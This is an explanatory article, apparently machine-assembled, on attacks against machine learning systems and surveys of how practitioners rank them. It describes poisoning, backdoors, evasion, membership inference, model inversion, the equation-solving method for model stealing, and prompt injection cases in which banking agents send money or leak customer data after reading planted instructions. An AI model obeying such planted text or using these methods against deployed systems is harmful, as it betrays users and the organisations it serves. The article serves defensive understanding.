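# How security and machine learning teams rank attacks on machine learning systems, and the tools they have against them

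## Attacks on machine learning systems and the teams that deal with them

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules that someone wrote down. To build a spam filter, for example, a training program adjusts a model until its answers fit a large set of past examples, and the model then handles new messages the same way. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. Someone who can influence the examples, choose the inputs or collect the answers may be able to mislead the model or extract its secrets without breaking into any computer. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such deliberate attacks and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference catalogue published by the US standards agency NIST, separates attacks on a model in training from attacks on a model already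 in use.

An imaginary bank serves as an example of where each attack enters. Its customer model estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan and how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. Its chat assistant looks up transactions and sends money when a customer asks. The assistant is an agent, meaning a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

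### From data collection to daily use

Poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves, so it can start while the bank is still gathering records. Without access to the bank's database, a fraud ring could open accounts, make hundreds of harmless payments in an unusual pattern, let the bank's staff record them as legitimate and wait for the next retraining. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning, because the attacker supplies examples that someone else labels in good faith. A small share of bad data can do a lot of damage. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where an 8% share of malicious samples changed the dose by 75% for half the patients. Real cases are harder to find, since the attacker needs some influence over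 training. Those in the NIST catalogue involve systems that keep learning from data the public supplies, such as Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to retrain by sending it millions of emails.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a chosen trigger in the input. The bank might acquire one by downloading a ready-made model or paying an outside firm to train one. In a well-known demonstration, researchers built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign only when the stop sign carried a special sticker. At the bank, the trigger could be an odd word in the payment reference. A model with a backdoor performs well on ordinary test data, so it would probably pass the bank's checks before release. Some backdoors also survive further training on the buyer's own data.

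Once a model is in use, attackers can alter an input so that the model misjudges it. This is called evasion, and the altered input is an adversarial example. Researchers usually compute the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer, and recent methods that see only the answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Criminals seem to manage with simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. In another case, according to US prosecutors, a man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service. At the bank, a fraudster could reword a loan application until its score improves.

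In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a given record was in its training data. Training reduces the model's error on the examples it sees, so the error tends to be lower on those examples than on new ones. The attacker submits a person's record, measures the error and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. If a bank trained the model only on customers who had missed payments, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person missed payments.

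Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from a model's outputs. In work that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers used only a person's name and access to a face recognition model to rebuild a portrait that let crowd workers pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. They also used a model trained on a survey about steak and risk-taking to infer which respondents had admitted to cheating on a partner. According to the NIST catalogue, inversion recovers a typical example of a class and cannot directly recover a stored record, but when each class is one person's face, the typical example can still identify that person.

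Model stealing is copying a model's behaviour by querying it and training on the answers, or, for simple models, solving for the contents directly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little this can take. Suppose the bank uses logistic regression and returns a probability p with each decision. The model computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

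where x holds d facts about the applicant, w holds a weight for each fact and β is a constant. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns. An attacker who sends d + 1 random applications can, with high probability, solve for the whole model.

This algebra does not work on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, so Tramèr and colleagues wrote a search method for them. They used it to copy a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML, with 1,150 queries in 631 seconds. The copy matched the original on every input they tested. The service was real, but they had trained the original model themselves, in their own account. Withholding the probabilities slows attackers but does not stop them. Attacks that used only the final decision still worked, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

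The chat assistant is also exposed to prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. A user can type the attack directly. In the indirect form, a third party puts it in something the assistant will read, such as a web page, a bill or the description line of a payment.

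*AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for attacks that plant instructions in the data an assistant reads, includes a banking assistant with 11 tools. In one task a customer asks the assistant to pay a bill, and in one attack the attacker tries to make it send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces a run from this banking suite with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, without added defences. The customer asks how much a New Year's gift cost. The transaction history contains a planted instruction to send money, and the model sends $10.99 to an unknown account before correctly telling the customer that the gift cost $200.

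Planted messages can also make an agent leak data. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used them to tell a fictitious banking agent to email the customer's details to an attacker. About 20% of attacks worked on most of the models they tested, all of which have since been superseded. A request that left out the password succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a request for the password alone failed on every model except Llama-4. These models seem to have learnt to refuse requests containing sensitive words more than to reject instructions from untrusted sources.

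### What each attack damages

Privacy risk is the risk that a system reveals training data, user data or other confidential information. Integrity risk is the risk that an attacker makes a system give wrong answers or take wrong actions. Inappropriate output is offensive, harmful or misleading content, whether or not an attacker provoked it. The bank can also lose the model itself, which took money and data to build.

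| Attack | Where it enters at the bank | Usual first harm | Harm that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Records collected for training | Integrity | Inappropriate output, if a chatbot learns from its users |
| Backdoor | A model or training service from outside | Integrity | Privacy or inappropriate output, depending on what the trigger unlocks |
| Evasion | Loan applications, payments, identity photos | Integrity | Inappropriate output, if the evaded model is a content filter |
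| Membership inference | The model's answers | Privacy | Extraction of whole training records |
| Model inversion | The model's answers | Privacy | Misuse of the recovered details, such as impersonation |
| Model stealing | The model's answers | Loss of the model | Privacy and integrity, through attacks rehearsed on the copy |
| Prompt injection | Text that the assistant reads | Integrity | Privacy and inappropriate output |

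Model stealing makes other attacks easier, so a team that counts only the lost revenue will underrate it. A thief with a copy of a bank's fraud model can test payments against it in private until one passes, and only then try the real system. Many inversion attacks also work better when the attacker can inspect the model's internals, and some types of model contain training records outright.

Published schemes classify attacks differently. In the NIST catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues count a stolen model as a privacy compromise, whereas Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners, treat it as harm to intellectual property. The second classification seems more useful to a bank, because the victim is the bank and not its customers. The NIST catalogue also has headings for availability (attacks that make a system slow or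 useless) and misuse (attempts to get round a generative model's restrictions). Misuse overlaps with inappropriate output but is narrower, since it always involves an attacker.

### Attacker or accident

A security failure is caused by an attacker, while a safety failure happens without one, when a system does what its training led it to do and the result is still harmful. *SoK* (2021), a review of machine learning governance, gives examples of both for the same kinds of harm. Even without an attacker, a model can memorise credit card numbers from its training data, or lose accuracy because the world has changed since that data was collected.

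Suppose the bank's model starts approving loans that go bad. A fraud ring may have poisoned the data, or interest rates may have risen and old repayment patterns no longer hold, a change known as drift. The wrong answers look identical in both cases. Retraining on recent records is a sensible response to drift, but after poisoning it may feed the model more of the attacker's data.

Logs may not show whether a failure was an attack or an accident. Siva Kumar and colleagues judged that seven of eleven kinds of attack break no access rule in the traditional sense, including poisoning, model inversion, membership inference and model stealing. The attacker sends the sort of request that any customer may send. It is therefore not very surprising that the practitioners who answered Grosse and colleagues did not distinguish safety from security. The NIST catalogue separates the two by leaving out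 accidental failures. This keeps its definitions clear, but the catalogue covers only some of the ways the bank's model can go wrong.

### The engineer and the security analyst

Attacks on machine learning systems concern both the developers who build the models and the people responsible for securing the organisation's infrastructure. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people in both roles at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which shares its title with the NIST catalogue. In some organisations the two roles were in separate teams, and in others the same person held both.

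The engineer normally watches the data and the model's accuracy on examples held back from training. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who did this kind of work, on projects such as sales forecasts and product recommendations. As the title suggests, some of them saw security as outside their field. The analyst watches for signs of intruders, such as phishing emails, malicious software, stolen passwords and logs of unusual activity on the organisation's machines. One analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box."

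The engineer and the analyst each miss some attacks. The engineer will probably notice crude poisoning because it lowers accuracy, but a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary data almost unchanged. The analyst sees a model thief only as a registered user with 1,150 valid requests, and only if the model's queries reach the analyst's logs. Someone who understood both the model and the logs might find that pattern odd, but Mink and colleagues found that machine learning and security teams worked in isolation, with no clear owner for the model's defence.

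Security and machine learning teams can share a measure of risk, the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its impact. In an invented example, a bank expects a one-in-five chance this year of a prompt injection costing $100,000, which is a risk of $20,000. A one-in-1,000 chance of a backdoor costing $30 million is a risk of $30,000, so the backdoor ranks higher. Halving the backdoor's probability would reverse the order, and hardly anyone knows such probabilities to within a factor of two. Siva Kumar and colleagues have developers estimate impact with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what access they have and what they want. They have an independent team estimate likelihood by red teaming, which is testing a system by trying to make it fail as an attacker or hostile user would.

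Both exercises can be part of a security development lifecycle, a set of security tasks for each stage of making and running software. Microsoft developed the practice in the early 2000s for conventional programs, so it did not originally cover attacks on models.

### Tay

Practitioners often cite Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as an example of an attack. Within 24 hours of its release, it was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, according to the BBC's report *Tay*, and Microsoft switched it off. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". He also admitted that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

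Vassilev and colleagues list Tay as the first real-world poisoning attack, and the better evidence supports this. Siva Kumar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft, write that a fraction of Tay's past conversations went back into its training and tainted later ones. However, PCWorld noted at the time that Lee had not explained how the attack worked, and that many people suspected a "repeat after me" request. Such a request would have poisoned Tay only if it learnt the phrases it repeated; otherwise, users had manipulated its inputs and left the model unchanged.

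People remember the harmful output of such attacks. A financial technology firm told the 2020 interviewers that it worried about an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay", although its system suggests financial products and tips. How far the comparison holds depends on whether strangers can add to that system's training data, as they could with Tay.

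## What practitioners say they fear most

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for their 2020 paper, including the financial technology firm that worried about another Tay. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields where security already mattered a great deal, such as finance, healthcare, government and cybersecurity. Most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe, and none was a start-up. The interviewers, all from Microsoft, spoke to a developer and a security analyst at each one.

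### One vote each

The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation the most. Respondents could pick only one.

| Attack | Picks | Usual first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | Integrity |
| Model stealing | 6 | Loss of the model |
| Model inversion | 4 | Privacy |
| Backdoor | 4 | Integrity |
| Membership inference | 3 | Privacy |
| Evasion (adversarial examples) | 2 | Integrity |

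The other five attacks on the list got no votes. They included physical adversarial examples, such as a doctored road sign, and attacks on the supply chain that provides an organisation's models.

Grouped by harm, attacks on integrity received 16 picks, attacks on the privacy of training data seven, and theft of the model six. These counts seem inconsistent with the paper's statement that organisations "care most about attacks that can lead to potential breach of privacy". One bank did tell the interviewers that it wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models and had no plan for doing so. But poisoning alone received more picks than model inversion and membership inference combined. Even if model stealing counts as a privacy attack, as it does in the NIST catalogue, privacy attacks received 13 picks, still fewer than attacks on integrity.

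Both results could still be right, because a single vote leaves out second choices. For example, among ten organisations, four might fear poisoning most and a privacy breach second, three might fear model theft most and a privacy breach second, and three might fear a privacy breach most and poisoning second. With one vote each, poisoning wins with four and privacy gets three. With two votes each, privacy gets ten, poisoning seven and theft three. Siva Kumar and colleagues did not ask for a full ranking, so nobody can check whether this happened. They do write that adversarial examples in the physical world "resonated" with respondents, although nobody voted for them, which suggests that it might have happened.

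The overlap between options may also have affected the tally. The interviewers illustrated backdoors and supply chain attacks with the same research paper, but backdoors got four votes and supply chain attacks got none. Someone who worried about downloading a tampered model could have chosen either. With so few organisations, two changed votes could have tied model stealing with poisoning.

Another problem is that the picks total 29, one more than the number of organisations. The entries in the paper's table of sectors also total 29, while those in its tables of company sizes and machine learning tools each total 28. Perhaps the interviewers counted one organisation twice, or a developer and an analyst at the same organisation may have disagreed and each got a vote, since the paper has no rule for settling such disagreements.

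The paper also gives two versions of its best-known figure, the share of organisations without the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. It is 25 of 28 (89%) in the introduction and 22 of 25 (88%) in the results section. The results section leaves out three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily, and the introduction's figure seems to include them as lacking tools. Even if all three had the right tools, the share would still be 79% (22 of 28).

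Most respondents knew little about the attacks they were voting on, which is a bigger reason to be cautious about the results. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One respondent called attacks on the organisation's models an "unknown unknown", and an analyst thought the subject looked "futuristic". All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

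Many analysts also assumed that popular machine learning toolkits were already hardened against such attacks. Ten organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to handle robustness. This may be why nobody voted for attacks by a malicious provider or through the supply chain. The votes probably reflect first reactions to an unfamiliar list more than settled priorities.

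### Before anyone mentions an attack

Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem by starting their 2022 survey with an open question. The anonymous online questionnaire had 32 questions, and they did not pay respondents. They first approached people they knew, then sent direct messages to members of online groups for machine learning practitioners. The 139 respondents worked for organisations in at least 26 countries, and about two-thirds were machine learning engineers, researchers or data scientists.

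About 29% of respondents said they knew about adversarial machine learning. That is probably a higher share than in the profession at large, because one of the online groups was for users of a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people also declined after looking at the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little or saw no relevance to their work.

The opening question asked for the most pressing security challenges in the respondent's daily work and in the organisation's AI systems. At that point the questionnaire had not described any attack. Nearly everyone answered, and two of the researchers sorted the answers into categories. A single answer could fall into several categories, so the counts below are mentions, not people:

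- Data, such as leaks, sensitive records or the difficulty of sharing data safely: 52
- Ordinary security, such as access control or flaws in open-source software: 35
- Adversarial machine learning: 21
- Organisational problems, such as convincing managers that a risk exists: 20
- Privacy, including compliance with privacy law: 16
- Problems with machine learning that need no attacker, such as drift: 10

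Poisoning came up seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. The large data category is hard to interpret because 17 of its mentions were little more than "data security", which could mean stolen data, poisoned data or data of poor quality. But another 11 were about leaks, and another 17 were about sensitive data such as health records. Together with the 16 privacy mentions, 44 mentions were about exposing information.

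The claim that organisations care most about privacy fits these answers far better than it fits the 2020 votes. The two probably differ because people fear a leak by any route, including a stolen password or a file sent to the wrong person, while a list of attacks on models includes only membership inference and model inversion. Someone who worries about leaks may find neither a very convincing threat and vote for poisoning.

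In the open answers, respondents mentioned ordinary security more often than adversarial machine learning, although the question was specifically about AI systems. One respondent reasoned that traditional attacks apply to AI as well and "still seem to be most prevalent". The analysts interviewed in 2020 held the same view. Security teams also still rely on ordinary tools for protection, according to responses from over 300 security professionals described in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026).

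### When people rate each attack

Grosse and colleagues then described five real attacks, without naming them, and asked respondents how relevant each was to their work. Respondents could choose one of four ratings, from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", or say that they did not know or did not understand. Poisoning again came first, with an average of 2.37, followed by evasion (1.99), backdoors (1.76), and membership inference and model stealing (1.71 each). The averages include a code for replies without a rating, which seems to lower them, so an attack that many respondents did not understand may look like one they judged irrelevant.

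The researchers present this as confirmation that poisoning is the most feared attack, but their appendix gives a reason to doubt it. Everyone saw the attacks in the same order, starting with poisoning, and the averages for the real attacks never rise from one question to the next. The researchers suspect that respondents were getting tired, though they allow that poisoning may really be feared more. The differences among the other four attacks are small enough to be due to chance. Shuffling the order for each respondent would have helped separate fatigue from fear, but the survey software did not allow this for these questions.

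The questionnaire also contained a made-up attack, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Some respondents rated it as highly relevant, but its average score was 0.26, far below the real attacks, so most respondents were not just agreeing with whatever they read. The average rose again to 1.71 for the next real attack, so fatigue cannot fully explain the drop.

The mix of employers also matters. The 15 respondents who worked in IT security gave backdoors and poisoning an average of 3.0 each, while everyone else gave backdoors an average of 1.6. Cybersecurity was the largest sector in the 2020 interviews, with ten organisations. Replacing those ten with retailers or carmakers might well have changed the order, and Siva Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that physical adversarial examples ranked low because nobody in their sample made cars or drones.

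### How many had seen an attack

Grosse and colleagues also asked whether respondents had already experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes, and eight of them had seen more than four. When asked to describe the most severe case, most did not identify an attack on machine learning. Nine replies were empty or too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described other ordinary incidents, such as criminals using the organisation's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

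Only five replies, 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on machine learning. Three were cases of evasion. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous routes, though both respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose.

The remaining two cases were poisoning. One respondent wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other described how a partner company's employees, who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. They needed no hacking skills because their job already let them change the training data.

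At most three of the 139 respondents described a case with a likely attacker. The true rate could be higher, because up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience and because some attacks, especially model stealing, are hard for victims to notice. Excluding all 35 academics would raise the share who reported an attack on machine learning to only about 5%. Half of the respondents rated the risk of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high.

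Later surveys have reported much higher rates. According to SC Media's *AI data poisoning prevalence examined*, 26% of US and UK organisations in a 2025 survey by the compliance company IO had experienced data poisoning. The rate may be higher because attacks became more common in the three years between the surveys, and because an organisation has more chances to see one than a single employee does. But only about one in five of the people who told Grosse and colleagues that they had seen a circumvention described an attack on machine learning. Without descriptions to check, it is hard to know how many of the organisations in the 26% had actually experienced data poisoning.

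### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI and careless use

Recent surveys of "AI risk" often mix problems that have little in common. At the imaginary bank, a planted instruction that makes the chat assistant send money is an attack on AI. A cloned voice that persuades a clerk to send money is an attack made with AI, and it would work just as well on a bank that used no AI. A clerk who pastes customers' records into a public chatbot is using AI carelessly, which can happen without an attacker. Securing the assistant would help with only the first of these problems.

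Three surveys from 2026 cover practitioners' concerns. In September, O'Reilly Media, a publisher that also sells technical training, surveyed 209 security professionals. *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026) presents the results, and *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports the main figures. Respondents could evidently name several concerns, since the shares add up to more than 100%.

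PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) ranks attacks on AI systems first among the cyber threats that organisations are least prepared to address. The consulting firm surveyed 3,934 executives in 71 countries between May and July. More than a third came from companies with revenues of at least $5 billion.

The security company Bitdefender paid the research firm Censuswide to survey 1,201 IT and security professionals at companies with 500 or more employees. The respondents came in equal numbers from France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bitdefender's *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026) gives the share who rated each of several AI scenarios a high or extreme risk.

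| Worry | Kind | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | Attack on AI | PwC | 50% |
| Adversarial attacks | Attack on AI | PwC | 52% |
| Data poisoning | Attack on AI | PwC | 52% |
| Prompt injection | Attack on AI | O'Reilly | 11% |
| Autonomous botnets | Attack with AI | PwC | 53% |
| Malware that rewrites itself | Attack with AI | Bitdefender | 55.9% |
| Deepfakes and cloned voices in fraud | Attack with AI | Bitdefender | 51.9% |
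| Phishing written by AI | Attack with AI | O'Reilly | About 25% |
| Staff leaking data into public language models | Careless use | Bitdefender | 53.5% |
| Data leaking through commercial AI tools | Careless use | O'Reilly | 49% |
| Staff trusting unchecked AI output | Careless use | O'Reilly | 49% |

The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages cannot be compared. In the O'Reilly survey, careless use clearly worried people most, and over half said that colleagues at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. Respondents encountered AI-written phishing more than any other attack (55% in the past year), but only a quarter counted it among their main concerns. Loukides suspects that they are used to it, because staff get regular training on phishing and filters catch many of the emails.

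Loukides considers the 11% for prompt injection too low, and cites a study that found hidden text meant to fool an AI in about one in 100 résumés. The figure may also understate how much people worry about the consequences. In a separate question about agents, respondents' top concern was agents with excessive permissions or no obvious owner. A planted instruction can lead to a lost payment when an agent has excessive permissions, so some respondents may have feared the damage without naming the attack. The 11% can't be compared with an earlier figure because the lists of attacks in the 2020 interviews and the 2022 survey didn't include prompt injection.

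PwC's categories mix attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. It lists adversarial attacks and data poisoning as "AI-enabled attacks", alongside AI-directed botnets. The first two normally target a model, and an attacker can carry them out without AI. Respondents who took the heading literally may have been thinking of something else, such as malware that an AI system adapts to its target.

In Bitdefender's survey, 45% of respondents chose internal AI systems and language models when asked which environments concerned them most, and 44% chose cloud infrastructure. That difference is well within sampling error, which is about three points either way for a random sample of this size. In the same survey, 20.4% rated leaks by employees into public language models as a low or extremely low risk, which Bitdefender calls a "significant gap between perceived threat and actual exposure". The two results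 may not conflict, though, because a company's own models and its employees' use of public chatbots are separate problems.

Counts of AI-related incidents can also include organisations where no one attacked a model. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* covers a May 2026 study by the security company Check Point. Its categories were unauthorised use of AI (41%), AI-generated content in an attack such as phishing (37%) and sensitive data leaked to or through AI services (32%).

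In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their top concern about generative AI, up from 22% the year before. The share who chose attackers' growing capabilities fell from 47% to 29%. Different people may have answered each year, but the change is large, and it agrees with the O'Reilly result that leaks now worry security staff more than attackers who use AI do.

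### How the question changes the answer

None of these surveys measures fear directly. The 2020 interviewers asked about impact, Grosse and colleagues about relevance, PwC about preparedness and Bitdefender about risk. The imaginary bank could truthfully answer each question differently. A backdoor in the fraud model might do the most damage, careless staff might be the most likely source of harm, and the bank might be least prepared for prompt injection because the chat assistant is new. Being unprepared for a threat does not make it likely or damaging, so PwC's result is weak evidence about which risks are greatest.

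A threat's share of responses also depends on how many threats each respondent can pick. If each respondent picks k threats from a list of n, the average share per threat is k/n. In 2020, respondents picked one of eleven attacks, so the average was 9%, and poisoning's 34% was nearly four times that. PwC let respondents pick more, and half of the security and technology executives put attacks on AI systems in their top five (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*). If PwC's list had 15 threats, the average share would be 33%, and 50% would be only one and a half times that.

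This also makes it risky to compare PwC's results from year to year. Respondents to the previous edition, *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, ranked their top three threats, two fewer than in the current edition. Cloud-related threats led that list with 33% and have since risen to 40%, but the two extra picks could account for the whole increase. Concern about cloud threats may even have fallen relative to other threats.

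Rating scales have the opposite weakness, because respondents never have to choose. Anyone who finds AI alarming can rate every scenario as a high risk, and Bitdefender's four highest scenarios are within four percentage points of each other. Such ratings show that concern is widespread but are a poor guide to what to deal with first. The 2026 results also lack the baseline that the 2022 survey got by including a made-up attack, which showed how much concern a description alone can produce.

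A survey's subject can also change how respondents rank threats. Phishing came first, at 55.4%, in O'Reilly's 2024 general security survey, according to Help Net Security's *CISSP and CompTIA Security+ lead as most desired security credentials*. Two years later, in a survey about AI, only a quarter of respondents named AI-written phishing as a main concern. Security staff probably still worried about phishing, but respondents to the AI survey likely looked for risks that seemed specific to AI and did not count better-written phishing among them.

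Managers and practitioners also answer differently. In the Bitdefender survey, 57.8% of managers believed they had full visibility into how employees used AI, compared with 45.9% of practitioners. PwC surveyed executives, so their answers may reflect where budgets are going more than what people monitoring the logs encounter.

PwC, Bitdefender and Check Point all sell security services or products, so they benefit from results that show unmet needs. That doesn't make their figures wrong, but it can affect which comparisons they publish. Sussman (2026) writes in *2026 Cybersecurity Assessment*, on Bitdefender's blog, that worry about AI distracts organisations from more common attacks. Sussman's evidence is that 84% of high-severity attacks in Bitdefender's data abused legitimate tools already on the victim's machines, while only one in five respondents put this technique among their top three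 threats.

The warning is reasonable and fits the open-ended answers from 2022, in which ordinary security outweighed attacks on models. The comparison is less convincing, because many attacks, including ransomware, involve abuse of legitimate tools. A respondent who ranked ransomware first may have been thinking of the same incidents.

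## How practitioners decide whether an attack applies to them

In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents rated each attack and explained the rating in their own words. Most of their explanations were about whether an attacker could reach the data or the model, whether anyone would bother to attack, or how much harm the attack would do to their organization. No respondent described these as steps in a procedure, and the researchers sorted the replies into much finer categories, some of which appear below.

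| Attack | Dismissed: no access | Dismissed: doubts about the attacker | Dismissed: irrelevant to this use | Most common reason to worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 14 of 51 replies | 8 | 9 | Relevant to the respondent's application (10 of 69 replies) |
| Evasion | 11 of 49 | 7 | 10 | Worse model performance (11 of 54) |
| Membership inference | 3 of 45 | 3 | 10 | Data breach (21 of 45) |
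| Model stealing | 7 of 40 | 3 | 13 | Loss of intellectual property (8 of 45) |

A reply could contain several reasons, and the category "irrelevant to this use" mixes different kinds of reasons. For example, it includes a respondent whose organisation ran its own clinical studies, though the reason this person gave was that outsiders could hardly interfere with the data.

People who dismissed an attack wrote mostly about access, motive and their own use of the model, while people who took it seriously wrote more about consequences. This may be because they checked access first and stopped if they thought an attacker wouldn't have it. Checking in that order saves effort, but people who wrongly rule out access never consider how much damage the attack could do.

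### Access

Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often cited a lack of access. One wrote, "No one can access the training samples." A year later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners which parts of their systems third parties could reach (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Of those practitioners, 71.6% said that third parties had no access to the training data, and 6.6% said it was public.

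However, closed training data often includes public data. Among respondents with closed training data, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% got some of their data from public sources, and 10% got more than three-quarters of it there. An attacker could poison a company's data without entering its network by editing a web page that the company later collects. The researchers do not know how well companies check public data, so checks may already block some of these attacks. Outside models, which 48.1% of respondents took and trained further, can also carry backdoors.

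Model stealing and membership inference usually require the attacker to query the model. Practitioners who dismiss these attacks for lack of access are often right, since 48.1% of respondents said outsiders could not query their model at all. Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no measurable effect on how open their systems were. Companies probably base that decision on what they sell rather than on security.

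Some respondents misunderstood what an attacker would need. In the 2022 survey, five replies dismissing evasion referred to the training data, although the attack alters the inputs to a trained model. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) examined such misunderstandings more closely in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system works and what can go wrong with it. The researchers interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and had them draw their own systems on a shared digital whiteboard. The interviewers then described specific attacks, and participants marked where each could enter the system.

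Many participants mixed attacks on models with ordinary security. One drew the backdoor attack as an arrow pointing at Python modules, because they took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software library. Another began by discussing evasion and ended by asking which keys an attacker would need. A third thought that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although an attacker could upload the poisoned data as a user.

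Anderson's *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* gives the practitioners some support, though. It describes an exercise in which a Microsoft team attacked systems that relied on machine learning. The lesson was that access control and permissions were still the most important protection. If only employees can query a model, the login keeps outsiders from stealing it through queries. This reasoning fails when a system accepts data from the public, because a customer can attack it without stealing credentials.

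In their drawings, 11 of the 15 participants presented their project as a sequence of steps, and six described several models or pipelines, whereas most research examines a single model in isolation. This wider view should make it easier to notice where outside data comes in, but it also made some answers vague. One participant, for example, located the threats "everywhere".

### Motive

Across the four attacks, respondents to the 2022 survey expressed doubts about the attacker 21 times. Seven of the 15 interviewees also doubted attackers' motivation or abilities. One, who worked in medicine, could not see what anyone would gain from fooling the company's model. Another ran an image-upload service whose users might try to get round the rules, but had not seen much of this and so considered it "not really a concern". Four others placed the responsibility with someone else, such as a client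 or another team.

Teams can easily underestimate motive if they imagine an attacker with a degree in machine learning. An interviewee who worked in cybersecurity told Bieringer and colleagues about "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI", who had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. The motive can also have little to do with the model's output. The employees who sabotaged training labels, for instance, felt threatened by automation.

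An attacker's motive also depends on their access to the model. In their 2023 paper, Grosse and colleagues assume that attackers act only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a copy of a model is worth $5,000 to a small competitor. Bribing an employee to get it would cost more than that and might lead to prison, so the competitor wouldn't try. If the model is on a public website, copying it might take only $50 of computing and an afternoon's work, which would make the attack worthwhile.

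### Cost

Fear of a data breach was the most common reason for concern about any of the attacks, with 21 mentions. Some respondents may have overestimated what membership inference reveals, since the attacker must already have the record. The questionnaire described the attack correctly but added that the attacker queries the model "to obtain crucial information about the used training data", which sounds more like extracting the records. Membership inference can still do serious harm, as in the earlier example of customers who had missed payments.

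Respondents considered how model stealing would affect the business. They mentioned intellectual property eight times, profit for a competitor five times and financial loss four times. Three people dismissed the attack because their company replaced its models so often that an old copy was worth little. For poisoning, some respondents considered what a worse model would lead to, mentioning wrong decisions (four times), lost money (three) and bias (three).

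People who defend networks judge costs differently, because missing an attack can be far more expensive than raising a false alarm. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intruders. Each drew a workflow in which a language model helped with the work, then rated the likelihood and impact of five risks:

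- Hallucination, where the model makes things up
- Bias in the training data or output
- Drift, where the model becomes outdated
- Leaks of sensitive data
- Over-reliance, where staff stop checking the output

Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. If the model wrongly labels an alert harmless and the analyst believes it, the intruder stays in the network, whereas a false alarm takes up some of the analyst's time. Interviewees applied the same reasoning to bias, and their ratings varied with whether they expected it to cause missed attacks.

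Interviewees thought a leak would be very damaging, but almost all considered it easy to prevent by running the model on the organisation's own machines. Yet 19 of the 25 said they used commercial cloud models at work. Interviewees also rated over-reliance highly, but the researchers had chosen the five risks to be rated and deliberately left out attacks such as prompt injection and poisoning. Interviewees brought these attacks up anyway, often with strong concern.

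### Who worries and who adds defences

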